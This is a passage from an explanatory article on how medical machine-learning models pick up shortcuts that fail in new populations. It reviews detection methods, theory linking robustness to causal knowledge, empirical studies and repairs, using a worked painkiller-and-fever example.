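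Support devices include tubes such as chest drains, so the known drain shortcut may have contributed, though the study doesn't establish this. OODSelect finds the patients for whom better models do worse, but researchers still have to work out why. Salaudeen and colleagues tried using language and vision models to describe what the selected images had in common, but the descriptions were inconsistent and unreliable.

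The university's own news article, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), made a stronger claim. It quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages are the sizes of the largest sets with a correlation of −0.3 or below. In such sets, models that were better on average tended to do worse, but the best model did not necessarily come last. The sets also come from a search for the worst possible set, so they may not match any group a doctor would recognize.

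Salaudeen and colleagues write in one version of the abstract that the positive trend "is often" a product of averaging, and in the conference proceedings version that it "can be". The more cautious wording better fits the wide variation between data sets.

Few hospitals could run this test, because it requires correct labels for the new patients and hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same data. A hospital usually has one finished model. The researchers have published their selected sets, so developers who use the same public collections can at least test new models on them.

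### Results by subgroup

Once somebody suspects a cue, the simplest check is to compare the assistant's results for patients with and without it. This can work even with data from the first hospital, as long as some patients there have the cue without the disease, or the disease without the cue. Suppose the assistant flags anyone whose predicted risk is above 33%.

| First hospital | Took a painkiller | Took none |
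|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 800 of 800 | 0 of 200 |
| Well people flagged | 900 of 900 | 0 of 8,100 |

The model is right for 89% of all users, but the table shows that at this threshold its decision depends entirely on the painkiller. If the records had no exceptions, the top-right and bottom-left cells would be empty and the model would look perfect.

Oakden-Rayner's team measured the chest-drain problem this way, but first had to record which images showed a drain. Subgroup testing works only for cues that someone has recorded, and its results are unreliable for very small groups.

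A gap in a model's performance between groups does not prove that the model uses a shortcut. The disease may be harder to recognize in one group, or that group's labels may be less accurate. Researchers need another test to find out whether a shortcut causes the gap.

### Cases that differ in one fact

One such test changes a single fact in a case and keeps everything else the same. It doesn't require a second hospital, and often doesn't require new diagnoses.

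In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used this test to confirm that models relied on cues the researchers had planted. In one experiment, networks estimated a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray. The researchers added a hospital tag to the training images of children who had not reached puberty. They took untagged images that a model had placed in another category, added the tag, and counted how often the answer changed to "pre-puberty". If more than 85% changed, they classed the model as relying on the tag. They classed a model as normal only if fewer than 10% changed for every cue and category they tested.

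Changing a hospital tag should never change the estimate, but adding a painkiller to the record sometimes should, so a test that allows no change in either case would wrongly fail the better rule described earlier. For a patient with a fever, adding a painkiller lowers that rule's estimate from 67% to 47%, because painkillers suppress many of the fevers that illness causes, which makes a fever weaker evidence of illness in someone who has taken a painkiller. The trained model's estimate instead rises from 31% to 88%. For a patient without a fever, the better rule's estimate rises from 1.2% to 7%, because the painkiller may be hiding a fever.

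Changing the reason for the painkiller tests a language model more directly. One version of the case could say that the patient took it because they felt ill, and the other that a doctor prescribes it daily for headaches. The model should estimate a lower risk of infection in the second version. The altered transfusion case described earlier is a similar test.

The tester has to think of the right fact to change, so this method won't find a cue that nobody suspects. Edited cases can also be unrealistic. If somebody erases a chest drain from an X-ray, for example, the model may react to marks left by the editing. A changed answer shows that the model uses a cue, but not whether the cue will become unreliable at another hospital.

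### Models that use a cue more or less

Brown and colleagues tested for shortcuts by changing the model rather than the case. They wanted to know whether error rates differed between age groups because models used age as a shortcut. This is hard to judge because age also affects the real risk of many diseases.

Their network has a shared part that turns an X-ray into a set of features, and two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age. They can make the shared features contain more or less information about age by changing how strongly, and in which direction, the age output influences training. They trained five models at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125.

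For each model, they measured how accurately a simple predictor could work out a patient's age from the features, and how much the model's error rates varied with age. If a model uses age as a shortcut, removing information about age should make its error rates more even. The table shows the results for pleural effusion. A clearly negative correlation in the last column is evidence of a shortcut, because models with less information about age had more even error rates.

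| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Average AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Age link strengthened | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Age link removed | Close to 0 | 0.883 | 0.12 |

The test found a weak shortcut in the original data (p = 0.016), a much stronger one where the researchers had strengthened the link, and none where they had removed it. The researchers controlled the strength of the link, so these results are good evidence that the test works.

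They also showed that a model can contain information about a patient without misusing it. They compared models whose features could be used to predict age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in the models trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained with the strengthened link. A test that only measured how well age could be predicted from the features would not have distinguished the two groups.

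The method can also provide evidence against a suspected shortcut. In a skin-disease model, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, the features contained a lot of information about age, and performance differed by up to 53% per decade. But changing the amount of age information did not consistently change this difference in performance, so age was probably not acting as a shortcut. The difference may instead exist because acne looks different in older patients or because the training data include too few of them. By contrast, the method found a shortcut based on race in models that detect an enlarged heart.

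For the painkiller example, developers could train one model with the painkiller column and one without. At the 33% threshold, the first flags every well person who took a painkiller and no other well person, while the second flags 5% of well people in both groups. The difference in false alarms came from the column. But the second model detects only 40% of ill people who took a painkiller, compared with 90% of those who didn't. This gap remains because painkillers hide fevers, so it isn't a shortcut based on the column.

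This approach works only if the suspected shortcut feature has been identified and recorded in the data. It also requires access to the training process, so a hospital that buys a finished model can't use it. Brown and colleagues also note that their test detects whether a training method tends to produce a shortcut, but doesn't measure how strong the shortcut is.

### Explanation maps

Explanation methods seem able to reveal a cue that no one suspected. The most familiar is the saliency map, or heat map. If the map highlights a hospital tag instead of a bone, a doctor should be able to see the problem.

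Adebayo and colleagues tested this on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, using networks trained to rely on one of three planted cues: the hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They scored the similarity of heat maps on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and 1 means identical.

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well when the researchers knew about it and used images that contained it. In the hand X-rays, the four mapping methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. All four methods did poorly with the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there.

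The maps also gave false alarms. For normal models, which ignored the tag, they still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for similarity to the tag-only map. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that a model uses it.

Somebody who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. For three of the four methods, the shortcut models' maps of these images had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 with the normal models' maps, so the shortcut did change the maps. But a doctor with one model has no normal version to compare it with, and nothing in the map of an untagged image would point to a tag.

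The researchers then asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed model, with or without a warning about possible misleading cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median rating for models that relied on a planted cue.

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
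| Concept test | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

A concept test measures how much a concept chosen by the researcher, such as "stripes", affects the model's answer. It was the only method that led people to reject the faulty models, and they did so only after a warning. Without a warning, explanations lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, which suggests some doubt but not rejection. The cues were artificial, the task was about dogs, and only about half the participants had ever trained a model, so radiologists might rate the models differently.

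*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown cues. Researchers had no agreed way to evaluate explanations on this task, so the paper proposes one that can compare all types.

Another option is to compare a relevance map with the place where the evidence should be. If a disease has a visible lesion, doctors can outline it, and researchers can then check whether areas outside the outline influenced the model, without having to guess what the misleading cue might be. Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with breast ultrasound images in *Beyond Classification*. A vision transformer, a common type of image network, classified the images reliably but often gave high relevance to areas outside the lesion. ResNet-50, an older type of network, tended to focus on the lesion.

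This doesn't prove that the transformer used a shortcut. Bai and colleagues mention earlier work showing that such networks can store information about the whole image in background patches, so a highlighted background patch may contain information from the lesion. Their relevance score also measures how similar a patch's features are to the network's overall summary of the image, not how changing the patch would affect the diagnosis. Researchers could test that by altering the background and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

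When the inputs are named facts instead of pixels, researchers can sometimes read the rules a model has learned. That is how they found the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, which nobody had been looking for. The method only works if the reader knows enough medicine to recognize a dangerous rule, but "painkiller use raises the risk of infection" might not seem wrong to a doctor.

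## Must a model learn causes to avoid the failure?

A model can avoid the painkiller failure without learning what causes what, since deleting one column from its data is nearly enough. Coping with every change of that kind is much harder. The theorem of Richens and Everitt mentioned earlier shows that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model. An "agent" here is anything that chooses between options to get a good score, including a diagnostic assistant.

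### Regret and local interventions

Regret is the score an agent loses by not following the best policy for the population it faces:

regret = expected score of the best policy − expected score of the agent's policy

Suppose an assistant loses 7 points for each infection it misses and 3 for each false alarm. Its best policy is to flag anyone whose risk of infection is above 30%, the threshold used in earlier sections. The trained model's regret is zero among the training users because its risk estimates for them are exact. In the headache group, it flags all 10,000 people, of whom 9,000 are well, and loses 2.7 points per person. The best policy for that group flags only people with a fever. It raises 450 false alarms and misses 600 infections, losing about 0.6 points per person. The model's regret in this group is therefore about 2.1 points per person.

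The changes in the theorem are local interventions, which replace a variable's value using a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. For example, a faulty thermometer adds one degree to every temperature, and a standing prescription sets painkiller use to "yes" whatever it would have been. The theorem also covers mixtures, in which chance decides which intervention each patient gets. The clinic where 30% of patients have a standing prescription is a mixture of "set to yes" (30%) and "leave alone" (70%).

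The interventions are restricted in this way because a more general one could make illness depend on fever, which would create a loop if fever already depends on illness. Listing only the interventions that avoid loops would require already knowing the graph, which is what the theorem is meant to recover.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent is optimal under all mixtures of local interventions, its choices are enough to reconstruct the exact causal graph and its probabilities. If the agent has a little regret, the reconstruction may miss weak arrows, and its errors grow roughly in proportion to the regret. Conversely, they prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find a low-regret policy for a known change. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require an exact balance, as when a variable affects how much the score varies but never its average.

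### How choices reveal the graph

An observer could describe hypothetical populations to the assistant and note whom it would flag in each. In one, everybody takes painkillers and a share q have an infection. If q is tiny, the assistant flags nobody. As q rises, it starts to flag patients with a fever, and later those without one too. The table gives the values of q at which a perfect assistant would switch, based on the same invented numbers as before. All the patients in the first and last rows have taken a painkiller.

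| Population | Switch for patients with a fever | Switch for patients without a fever |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes painkillers | 5% | 40% |
| Nobody takes painkillers | 2% | 80% |
| People take painkillers as the training users did | 0.7% | 8% |

At each switch the patient's risk is exactly 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. When everyone takes painkillers, this gives

q / (1 − q) × P(symptom | ill) / P(symptom | well) = 3/7

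From the two switch points, the observer can calculate that a fever is 8 times as common in the ill as in the well, and that having no fever is 0.63 times as common. Only fever rates of 40% in the ill and 5% in the well fit both figures. The observer has now worked out how often infections cause a fever in people on painkillers without seeing any patient records.

The arrows come from comparing switch points across populations. The switch points differ depending on whether everyone or nobody takes painkillers, so painkillers must affect fever. Among patients who took a painkiller, the switch comes much earlier when people follow their old habit than when everyone has to take one, so illness must affect who takes painkillers.

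Richens and Everitt apply this idea to any finite set of variables, including ones the agent never observes. They also used it to recover causal structure from agents' choices in simulated environments. The trained model would fail the observer's test because it has no input for a description of the population, so its answers would not change when that description did.

Whether an agent has "learned a causal model" in this sense depends on its choices, not its inner workings. Richens and Everitt describe the agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. A huge table of memorized answers would qualify if all the answers were right.

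### When the change is hidden

In the theorem, the agent knows what has changed, which makes its task easier. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent that had to work out the change for itself would need at least the same knowledge.

But causal knowledge may not be enough when the change is hidden. Users in the training data and headache patients can have identical records but different risks, so even an assistant with a perfect causal model needs to find out about the prescription. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proposes a planning method for such cases that updates the probability of each possible change along with its estimate of the current situation.

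The theorem also requires low regret under interventions on every variable in the environment, including unrecorded common causes such as smoking in the aspirin example. No hospital could test an assistant on all of these. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent with low regret under fewer interventions would still have learned some causal relations, though not the whole graph.

They compare such an agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a particular treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them by making random decisions, so she must already know how the treatment affects diseases and symptoms to make good ones.

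The training data also limit what a model can learn. Among the training users, 500 of the 950 people with a fever are ill (53%), compared with 500 of the 9,050 without (5.5%). If we ignore the painkiller column, these figures fit both a world where illness causes fever and one where fever causes illness. If a new drug prevents all fevers, 10% of people are still ill in the first world, but only 5.5% in the second. A training method that uses only these records can't guarantee a good answer, however powerful it is. Richens and Everitt therefore conclude that adapting to new populations includes a hidden problem of causal discovery.

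### Extending the theorem to prescribing

The original theorem covers diagnosis but not prescribing, because it assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the situation it is scored on.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that the result still holds when the agent's actions affect its environment. The paper's algorithm extracts causal knowledge from the best policies under different changes, and can also use causal facts that researchers already know. It applies to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the situation, as a doctor does over several appointments. The paper also identifies conditions under which one robust agent's choices are enough to find the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

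The extension implies that a headache assistant scored on patients' later headaches must have learned how painkillers affect those headaches if the assistant copes with all the relevant changes. It doesn't imply this for a model scored on matching doctors' prescriptions. To keep matching them under every change, that model would have to learn what makes doctors prescribe, but not whether the painkillers help.

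### One change requires much less

A model can avoid the original painkiller failure without most of this knowledge. The table shows the regret per person for the trained model and for the model retrained without the painkiller column. The table's last column shows the case where half of the headache group has caught an infection.

| | Training users | Headache group | Headache group in an epidemic |
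|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Painkiller column deleted | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |

Without the column, the model's risk estimates for the headache group are slightly wrong, but they are on the correct side of 30%, so it makes the best decisions. The model needed no causal knowledge to do this, and the developers needed to know only that painkiller habits might change.

In the epidemic, the same model makes serious mistakes. A patient in the headache group without a fever now has a 39% risk, because painkillers hide so many fevers, but the model still estimates 5.5%. The original model does well only by luck, because it flags everyone in the headache group, which happens to be the best policy in an epidemic. A model with the full causal graph, given information about the painkillers and the epidemic, would get both cases right without relying on luck.

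A model must therefore learn more about the causal graph for each additional change it has to handle. Whether that is worth the effort depends on which changes happen.

### Sixteen tasks where causal features lost

The strongest evidence that causal knowledge may not be worth the effort comes from Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, presented at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference. For each of 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, they trained models on some groups of people or places and tested them on others. They used published research, and a medical practitioner's advice for some tasks, to decide which features caused the outcome.

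In the diabetes example, the groups were defined by race. The causal features included education and past smoking. Obesity was only "arguably causal" because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain. High blood pressure was "anti-causal" because diabetes raises the risk of it.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate on both familiar and new groups, within the margins of error. In 7 of the tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome. Their accuracy fell less on new groups than that of the models using every feature in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and there the causal model simply predicted the most common outcome. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy on new groups in all five tasks that had them.

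Choosing the wrong features probably doesn't explain this. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time and tested 500 random sets of features for each task. Almost none beat the full set. The exception was predicting students' answers, where some models did better without the feature for the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause. Training methods designed to find causal relationships did no better than ordinary models using the arguably causal features.

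#### Causal features are not a causal model

These results don't contradict the theorem. A "causal predictor" in this study is a model that uses only causes of the outcome, but in diagnosis the most useful facts are usually effects of the disease, such as symptoms. The painkiller example includes no demographics, so a causes-only model would have no inputs. It would give everybody a 10% risk and flag nobody, and would therefore miss every infection. Its regret would be about 0.3 among the training users and 0.1 in the headache group, so it would avoid the trained model's worst failure. The theorem doesn't imply that a model should discard symptoms. An agent with the full causal model would use them and adjust for the painkillers.

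The theory behind causes-only models guarantees only their worst-case performance. If the data include all of an outcome's direct causes, and the way they produce it never changes, a model that uses only those causes has the smallest possible worst-case error when everything else can change without limit. When the changes are mild, a model that also uses other features can easily be more accurate. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift. They accept the theory but doubt that its assumptions fit data like theirs.

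#### Why extra features can help

To explain the result, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that populations often differ in a hidden common cause, and that a non-causal feature can help by standing in for it.

The earlier aspirin example shows how, with new invented numbers. Lung cancer affects 8% of smokers and 1% of everyone else, smoking isn't recorded, and doctors give aspirin to 60% of smokers and 10% of other patients. A model trained at a hospital where 20% of patients smoke estimates a 5.2% risk for patients on aspirin and 1.7% for the rest. A model trained there without the aspirin column estimates 2.4% for everyone. At a hospital where half the patients smoke, the true risks are 7.0% and 3.2%. Both models' estimates are too low, but those from the model with the aspirin column are closer on average and still distinguish the higher-risk group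 from the lower-risk one.

If a hospital instead has the same share of smokers but gives aspirin to 60% of patients whether or not they smoke, the average risk is 2.4% both for patients who get aspirin and for those who don't, and using the aspirin column makes the estimates worse. So a feature that isn't a cause can improve estimates when the hidden cause becomes more common but worsen them when treatment habits change, as they do in Everitt's example.

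Reddy and colleagues also built a simulation in which a model trained on data pooled from several environments learned that an outcome fell as a feature rose, although within each environment the two rose together. Several methods designed for changing environments made the same mistake. Adding a feature that carried information about the hidden cause improved predictions.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two other reasons why causal methods often perform worse in practice. The available data usually isn't enough to establish which features have a stable relationship with the outcome, and the stable features may predict it poorly.

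They then study a hospital that has a few labelled patients of its own and several candidate models based on causal knowledge. In their skin-cancer example, one candidate uses only causes of the disease. Another adds a symptom that may or may not look the same in the new population. For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that the new patients can reliably identify the better candidate only if the gap between the candidates' errors is larger than roughly

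log(number of candidates) / number of labelled patients

Below that size, no method can reliably do so. Large shifts in the population tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge helps most when the shift is large.

### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

A different reply is that common benchmarks, the standard data sets researchers use to compare methods, rarely test for shortcuts. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) worked out when testing a model on a new population can expose its reliance on a spurious association. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains that the association has to reverse or become much weaker in the new population.

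Under these conditions, the "accuracy on the line" pattern described earlier should disappear. Most of the leading benchmarks the researchers examined still showed it, so those benchmarks are probably poor tests of whether a model relies on shortcuts. In the paper's 2026 conference version, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that changed the associations in real data.

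The argument weakens the case against causal methods, but it doesn't show that they work. Models that rely on shortcuts will naturally do badly on a benchmark chosen because its associations reverse, and hospitals still need to know how often such reversals happen. An average can hide them, as in the chest X-ray study by Salaudeen and colleagues described earlier. Nastl and Hardt say it is up to supporters of causal methods to find real data sets where those methods succeed, and suggest two candidates from medicine, predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital and predicting hospital deaths after a change of record system.

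Even when a shift is harmful, current methods may not do much better than ordinary training. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added misleading cues to clinical data and reversed them in the test. Methods designed for changing populations clearly beat ordinary training only when the cue was extremely strong. In that case, ordinary models did worse than guessing, and the special methods did better but were still far behind a model trained on data without the cue.

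### Learning causes from other people's experiments

A model trained only on records may still learn what causes what, despite what the fever example suggests, because records can include experiments that other people carried out. A language model trained on medical papers, for example, has processed the results of thousands of randomized trials.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (NeurIPS 2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested how far such learning can go. They created systems of five variables, A to E, linked by a different causal graph each time. An expert program changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A neural network was trained only to copy the expert's actions.

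D never affected E in the training examples, even indirectly, but it had the strongest influence on E in the test. The network found this new link by running its own experiments and scored close to the best possible result. Its choices were much closer to the expert's than to those of rules based on correlations. It had learned a method for finding causes, including ones absent from its training examples.

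That method requires the model to experiment during testing. A medical assistant can ask a question or suggest a blood test, but it can't give people infections to see whether they take painkillers.

#### When explanations break a tie

Another of Lampinen and colleagues' experiments more closely resembles the records in which every ill person took a painkiller and no well person did. In each training scene, the correct object was the odd one out in colour, shape and texture at once, so nothing in the scenes showed which feature mattered. The network also learned to predict a written explanation that mentioned only one of these features. Later, when one object had the unique colour, another the unique shape and a third the unique texture, the network nearly always chose the object that was unique in the feature mentioned in its explanations.

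A note that a patient takes painkillers "daily for migraine" might help a medical model in the same way. But the network relied on whichever feature the explanations named, and it had no way to check the explanations against the scenes. Notes that consistently gave a wrong explanation would presumably mislead a model just as effectively.

The researchers also gave the language model Chinchilla four worked examples of a similar puzzle in text. It could then solve a version involving a feature that had never been the answer in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. All these tests used small, simple settings, and Lampinen and colleagues warn that confounding is still a problem for models that learn passively.

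### Will larger models outgrow the problem?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether training larger models on more data will fix this kind of causal confusion. Doubters point out that more varied data doesn't help if the model's inputs don't show which setting a case comes from. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of patients from the first hospital and the second, where ill and well patients take painkillers equally often. For patients with a fever who took a painkiller, the model estimates a 71% risk. The true risk is 88% at the first hospital and 47% at the second, so the estimate is wrong for both, and adding more patients in the same proportions would not change it.

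Optimists reply that a large model can often infer the missing information. For example, the style of a note may reveal the hospital it came from. Inferring the hospital could correct the model's estimates for the two hospitals, but it wouldn't provide a basis for estimates at a third.

The optimists' better argument is that people also learn most of their causal knowledge from books rather than experiments. A model that learns to predict medical texts well must pick up some of this knowledge, such as the fact that painkillers lower fevers.

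Sceptics answer that a model can learn the causal fact and the shortcut together, because both reduce its training error. The altered transfusion case described earlier fits this view. Further training on data from a new hospital might help, or it might just replace the old shortcut with one that works there. The disagreement is therefore more about how reliably large models use causal knowledge in unfamiliar cases than about whether they have it.

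### Predicting an assistant from its past behaviour

A hospital might watch an assistant do well for a while and infer that it will continue to do so, without asking whether it has learned causes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, examine how much such observation can establish. They assume that the agent performs competently where people have observed it and that an internal causal model guides its choices, then calculate limits on what it could do after conditions change.

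Suppose an assistant diagnoses the training users perfectly and is then told that everybody in a new group takes painkillers. The records show how often fever occurs in people who chose to take a painkiller, but not how often it would have occurred in the others if they had taken one. If everyone had taken one, between 320 and 520 of the 1,000 ill users would have a fever, as would between 45 and 8,145 of the 9,000 well users. An assistant could therefore fit the records and estimate the risk of illness at anywhere from 4% to 92% for a person with a fever, and from 5% to 44% for a person without one. Both ranges include the 30% threshold, so we can't tell from the assistant's past behaviour whom it will flag.

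The range is so wide because it allows absurd beliefs, such as that painkillers would give most healthy people a fever. If the hospital knows that the assistant's causal graph is the one in the painkiller example, with nothing hidden that affects both painkiller use and fever, the risk for someone with a fever must be 47%. Bellot and colleagues note that knowing the causal graph behind an agent's decisions can narrow the limits, while allowing for some incompetence widens them. They call an agent "weakly predictable" if observers can rule out at least one of its options as worse than another. Here, an assistant with a perfect record on the training users is not even weakly predictable.

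## Which repairs work, and what do they cost?

Deleting one column nearly fixes the original painkiller failure, but only because we know what went wrong. With a real model, developers must first find out what changed between the training patients and the new ones. Most repairs then need somebody to name the misleading cue and mark which patients have it, and this work is often the largest cost.

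### Working out what changed

Butler and colleagues start from four standard types of shift. Each changes part of the link between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts, and leaves another part unchanged.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | How common each kind of record is | The risk for a given record | A model trained on young patients meets older ones |
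| Concept | The risk for a given record | How common each kind of record is | A new treatment protocol changes patients' outcomes |
| Label | How common the disease is | How the disease shows up in records | One hospital sees more cases, with the same symptoms |
| Anti-causal features | How the disease shows up in records | How common the disease is | A new scanner makes the same disease look different |

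The headache group is a shift of the last type. A label shift is much easier to repair. If infections became twice as common among the training users and nothing else changed, the developers could multiply all the model's odds by 2.25. The risk for a user with a fever and a painkiller would then rise from 88% to 94%.

These types describe the statistics, but the right repair depends on the cause. Suppose the assistant's developers open a new site, and every record there contains "painkiller: yes". This could have at least three causes.

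| Cause | True risk with a fever | True risk without a fever | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes painkillers daily | 47% | 7% | Use the painkiller only to interpret the temperature |
| A new form says "yes" for anyone who owns painkillers | 53% | 5.5% | Bring back the old question |
| The site accepts only people who took a painkiller | 88% | 36% | None needed |

In the last case, the new patients are the painkiller takers from the old population, so the trained model's predictions are already correct for them. With the new form, people's habits haven't changed either, and the predictions will be correct again as soon as the form records what they took. A developer who looked only at the painkiller column could not distinguish these cases.

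Butler and colleagues add such causes to the causal graph as "shift variables", drawn as squares. Each square stands for a hospital or period and has arrows to whatever works differently there. For the cases in the table, the arrow would point to people's painkiller use, to the form, or to who gets into the data. In the paper's example, a wider screening programme for lung cancer finds some cancers earlier, when patients have lost less weight, so the arrow runs from the screening policy to weight loss.

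Drawing a graph's arrows correctly takes medical knowledge, and Butler and colleagues accept that real graphs are often incomplete or wrong. They reason through three medical case studies but report no trained models, so their paper is better evidence for diagnosing the shift than for any particular repair.

### Recording why and when the treatment began

The framework's first stage includes asking whether an important variable is missing. In the painkiller example, that variable is the reason for taking the drug.

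In the clinic where 30% of patients have a standing prescription, the rest behave like the training users. If the record includes the reason, the assistant can apply the better rule described earlier to patients with a prescription and the trained model to everyone else. The table shows the results for 10,000 patients at the 30% decision threshold. As before, the penalty is 7 points for a missed infection and 3 for a false alarm.

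| Model | Infections caught (of 1,000) | False alarms | Points lost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 986 | 3,614 | 1.09 |
| Painkiller column deleted | 470 | 450 | 0.51 |
| Reason recorded | 806 | 1,049 | 0.45 |

Deleting the painkiller column removes most of the false alarms but also makes the model miss over half the infections. Recording why each patient took a painkiller instead lets the model catch 336 of those missed infections, because painkiller use is still a useful sign of illness for most patients at this clinic.

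Recording when a treatment started can also help show whether the illness prompted it. If a patient began taking painkillers last year and fell ill on Tuesday, the illness can't be why they started. The date is less conclusive for slow diseases such as pancreatic cancer, which can cause pain for months before a diagnosis. Start dates also let developers test a model using only information from before treatment, as researchers did with Epic's sepsis alerts.

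Most of the effort goes into collecting the data, because somebody has to ask each patient and developers usually can't recover the answers from old records. The repair studies below all use images, so they don't test this approach. The case for it rests on the causal argument and invented numbers like these.

### Removing or reweighting the treatment

Butler and colleagues give a dementia example that closely resembles the painkiller problem. A model predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. Its inputs are a biomarker called p-tau217 and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. One clinic prescribes donepezil only when symptoms are advanced, so a patient there who takes it is probably close to severe dementia. Another clinic prescribes it at the first signs. A model trained on the first clinic's data will predict severe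 dementia for too many of the second clinic's patients.

Butler and colleagues would drop the drug from the model's inputs and keep the biomarker, which they expect to be stable. They say a developer could keep the drug if stress tests showed only a small loss at other clinics. In their account, dropping the drug is safe because it is only a sign of the underlying disease. But if a drug also changes the symptoms the model uses, as painkillers do, dropping it leaves an error.

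The alternative is to keep the drug and reweight the old records to match the new prescribing policy, which requires data from the new clinic. Ordinary importance weighting fails in the painkiller example because its weights depend only on the record, but weights that also depend on the diagnosis work. The developers would imitate the headache group by counting each ill training user who took a painkiller 1.25 times and each well one 10 times, and leaving out everyone else. The 320 ill users with a fever would then count as 400 and the 45 well users with a fever as 450, which gives the correct risk of 47%.

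To choose those weights, the developers must know how often ill and well people take painkillers at the new site, so they need diagnoses for at least some of the new patients. The weights also make 45 people count as 450, which magnifies any chance oddity in those 45.

Weighting can also correct selection bias. In another of Butler and colleagues' cases, a hospital admits people for severe heart failure or severe asthma. Asthma then looks protective in its records, because patients admitted without asthma must have had worse heart failure. The repair is to weight each patient by 1 divided by their chance of admission. In the earlier town example, where the clinic's records made painkillers look like evidence against infection, this would restore the true infection rate of 10% for both takers and non-takers. But the hospital can't estimate the chances of admission without data on people it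 never admitted.

### Balancing the data

Balancing means copying rare kinds of cases, or discarding common ones, until the cue no longer predicts the disease. If the developers copied training records until painkillers were equally common among ill and well users, and kept the share of ill users at 10%, a model trained on the result would learn the better rule, including the painkiller's effect on fever.

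The second condition matters because if the developers made all four combinations of illness and painkiller use equally common, the model would learn that half of all users are ill. It would then estimate an 89% risk of illness for someone who has a fever and has taken a painkiller, about the same as the original model's estimate.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared balancing with more complicated methods on three sets of images:

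- handwritten digits, where the cue was thick or thin writing
- chest X-rays with or without pleural effusion, where the cue was the patient's sex
- retinal scans with or without drusen (deposits under the retina), where the cue was artificial image noise

The cue matched the label in 95% of the training images but only 5% of the images in the hardest test. The table gives the AUC in that test.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
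|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Balancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Separation by distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Separation by distance correlation, plus balancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Separation by mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Balancing raised the chest X-ray model's score from worse than guessing to 0.84. It reached its best result on the X-rays in about 2 minutes, compared with 6 for ordinary training. But it requires the cue's value for every training image and some examples of each rare combination to copy.

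### Separating the disease from the cue

The other methods in the table change how the network represents an image. Adversarial training adds a second output that tries to predict the cue, and trains the shared features to make it fail. The separation methods split the network's features into a part for the disease and a part for the cue. Training then minimizes

prediction error + λ × dependence between the two parts

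where λ sets how strictly the parts must be independent. Distance correlation and mutual information are two ways of measuring dependence. Both are zero only when the parts are independent.

Separation made the patient's sex hard to recover from the disease part of the network. On the X-rays, a simple classifier could identify sex from that part 85% of the time after ordinary training, 67% after balancing, 54% with distance correlation plus balancing, and 52% with mutual information, where guessing would give about 50%. But diagnosis hardly improved. Both separation methods had an AUC of 0.85, only 0.01 above balancing alone and well within the variation between training runs. As the age experiments in chest X-rays showed earlier, a network can contain information about a patient without that information distorting its diagnoses.

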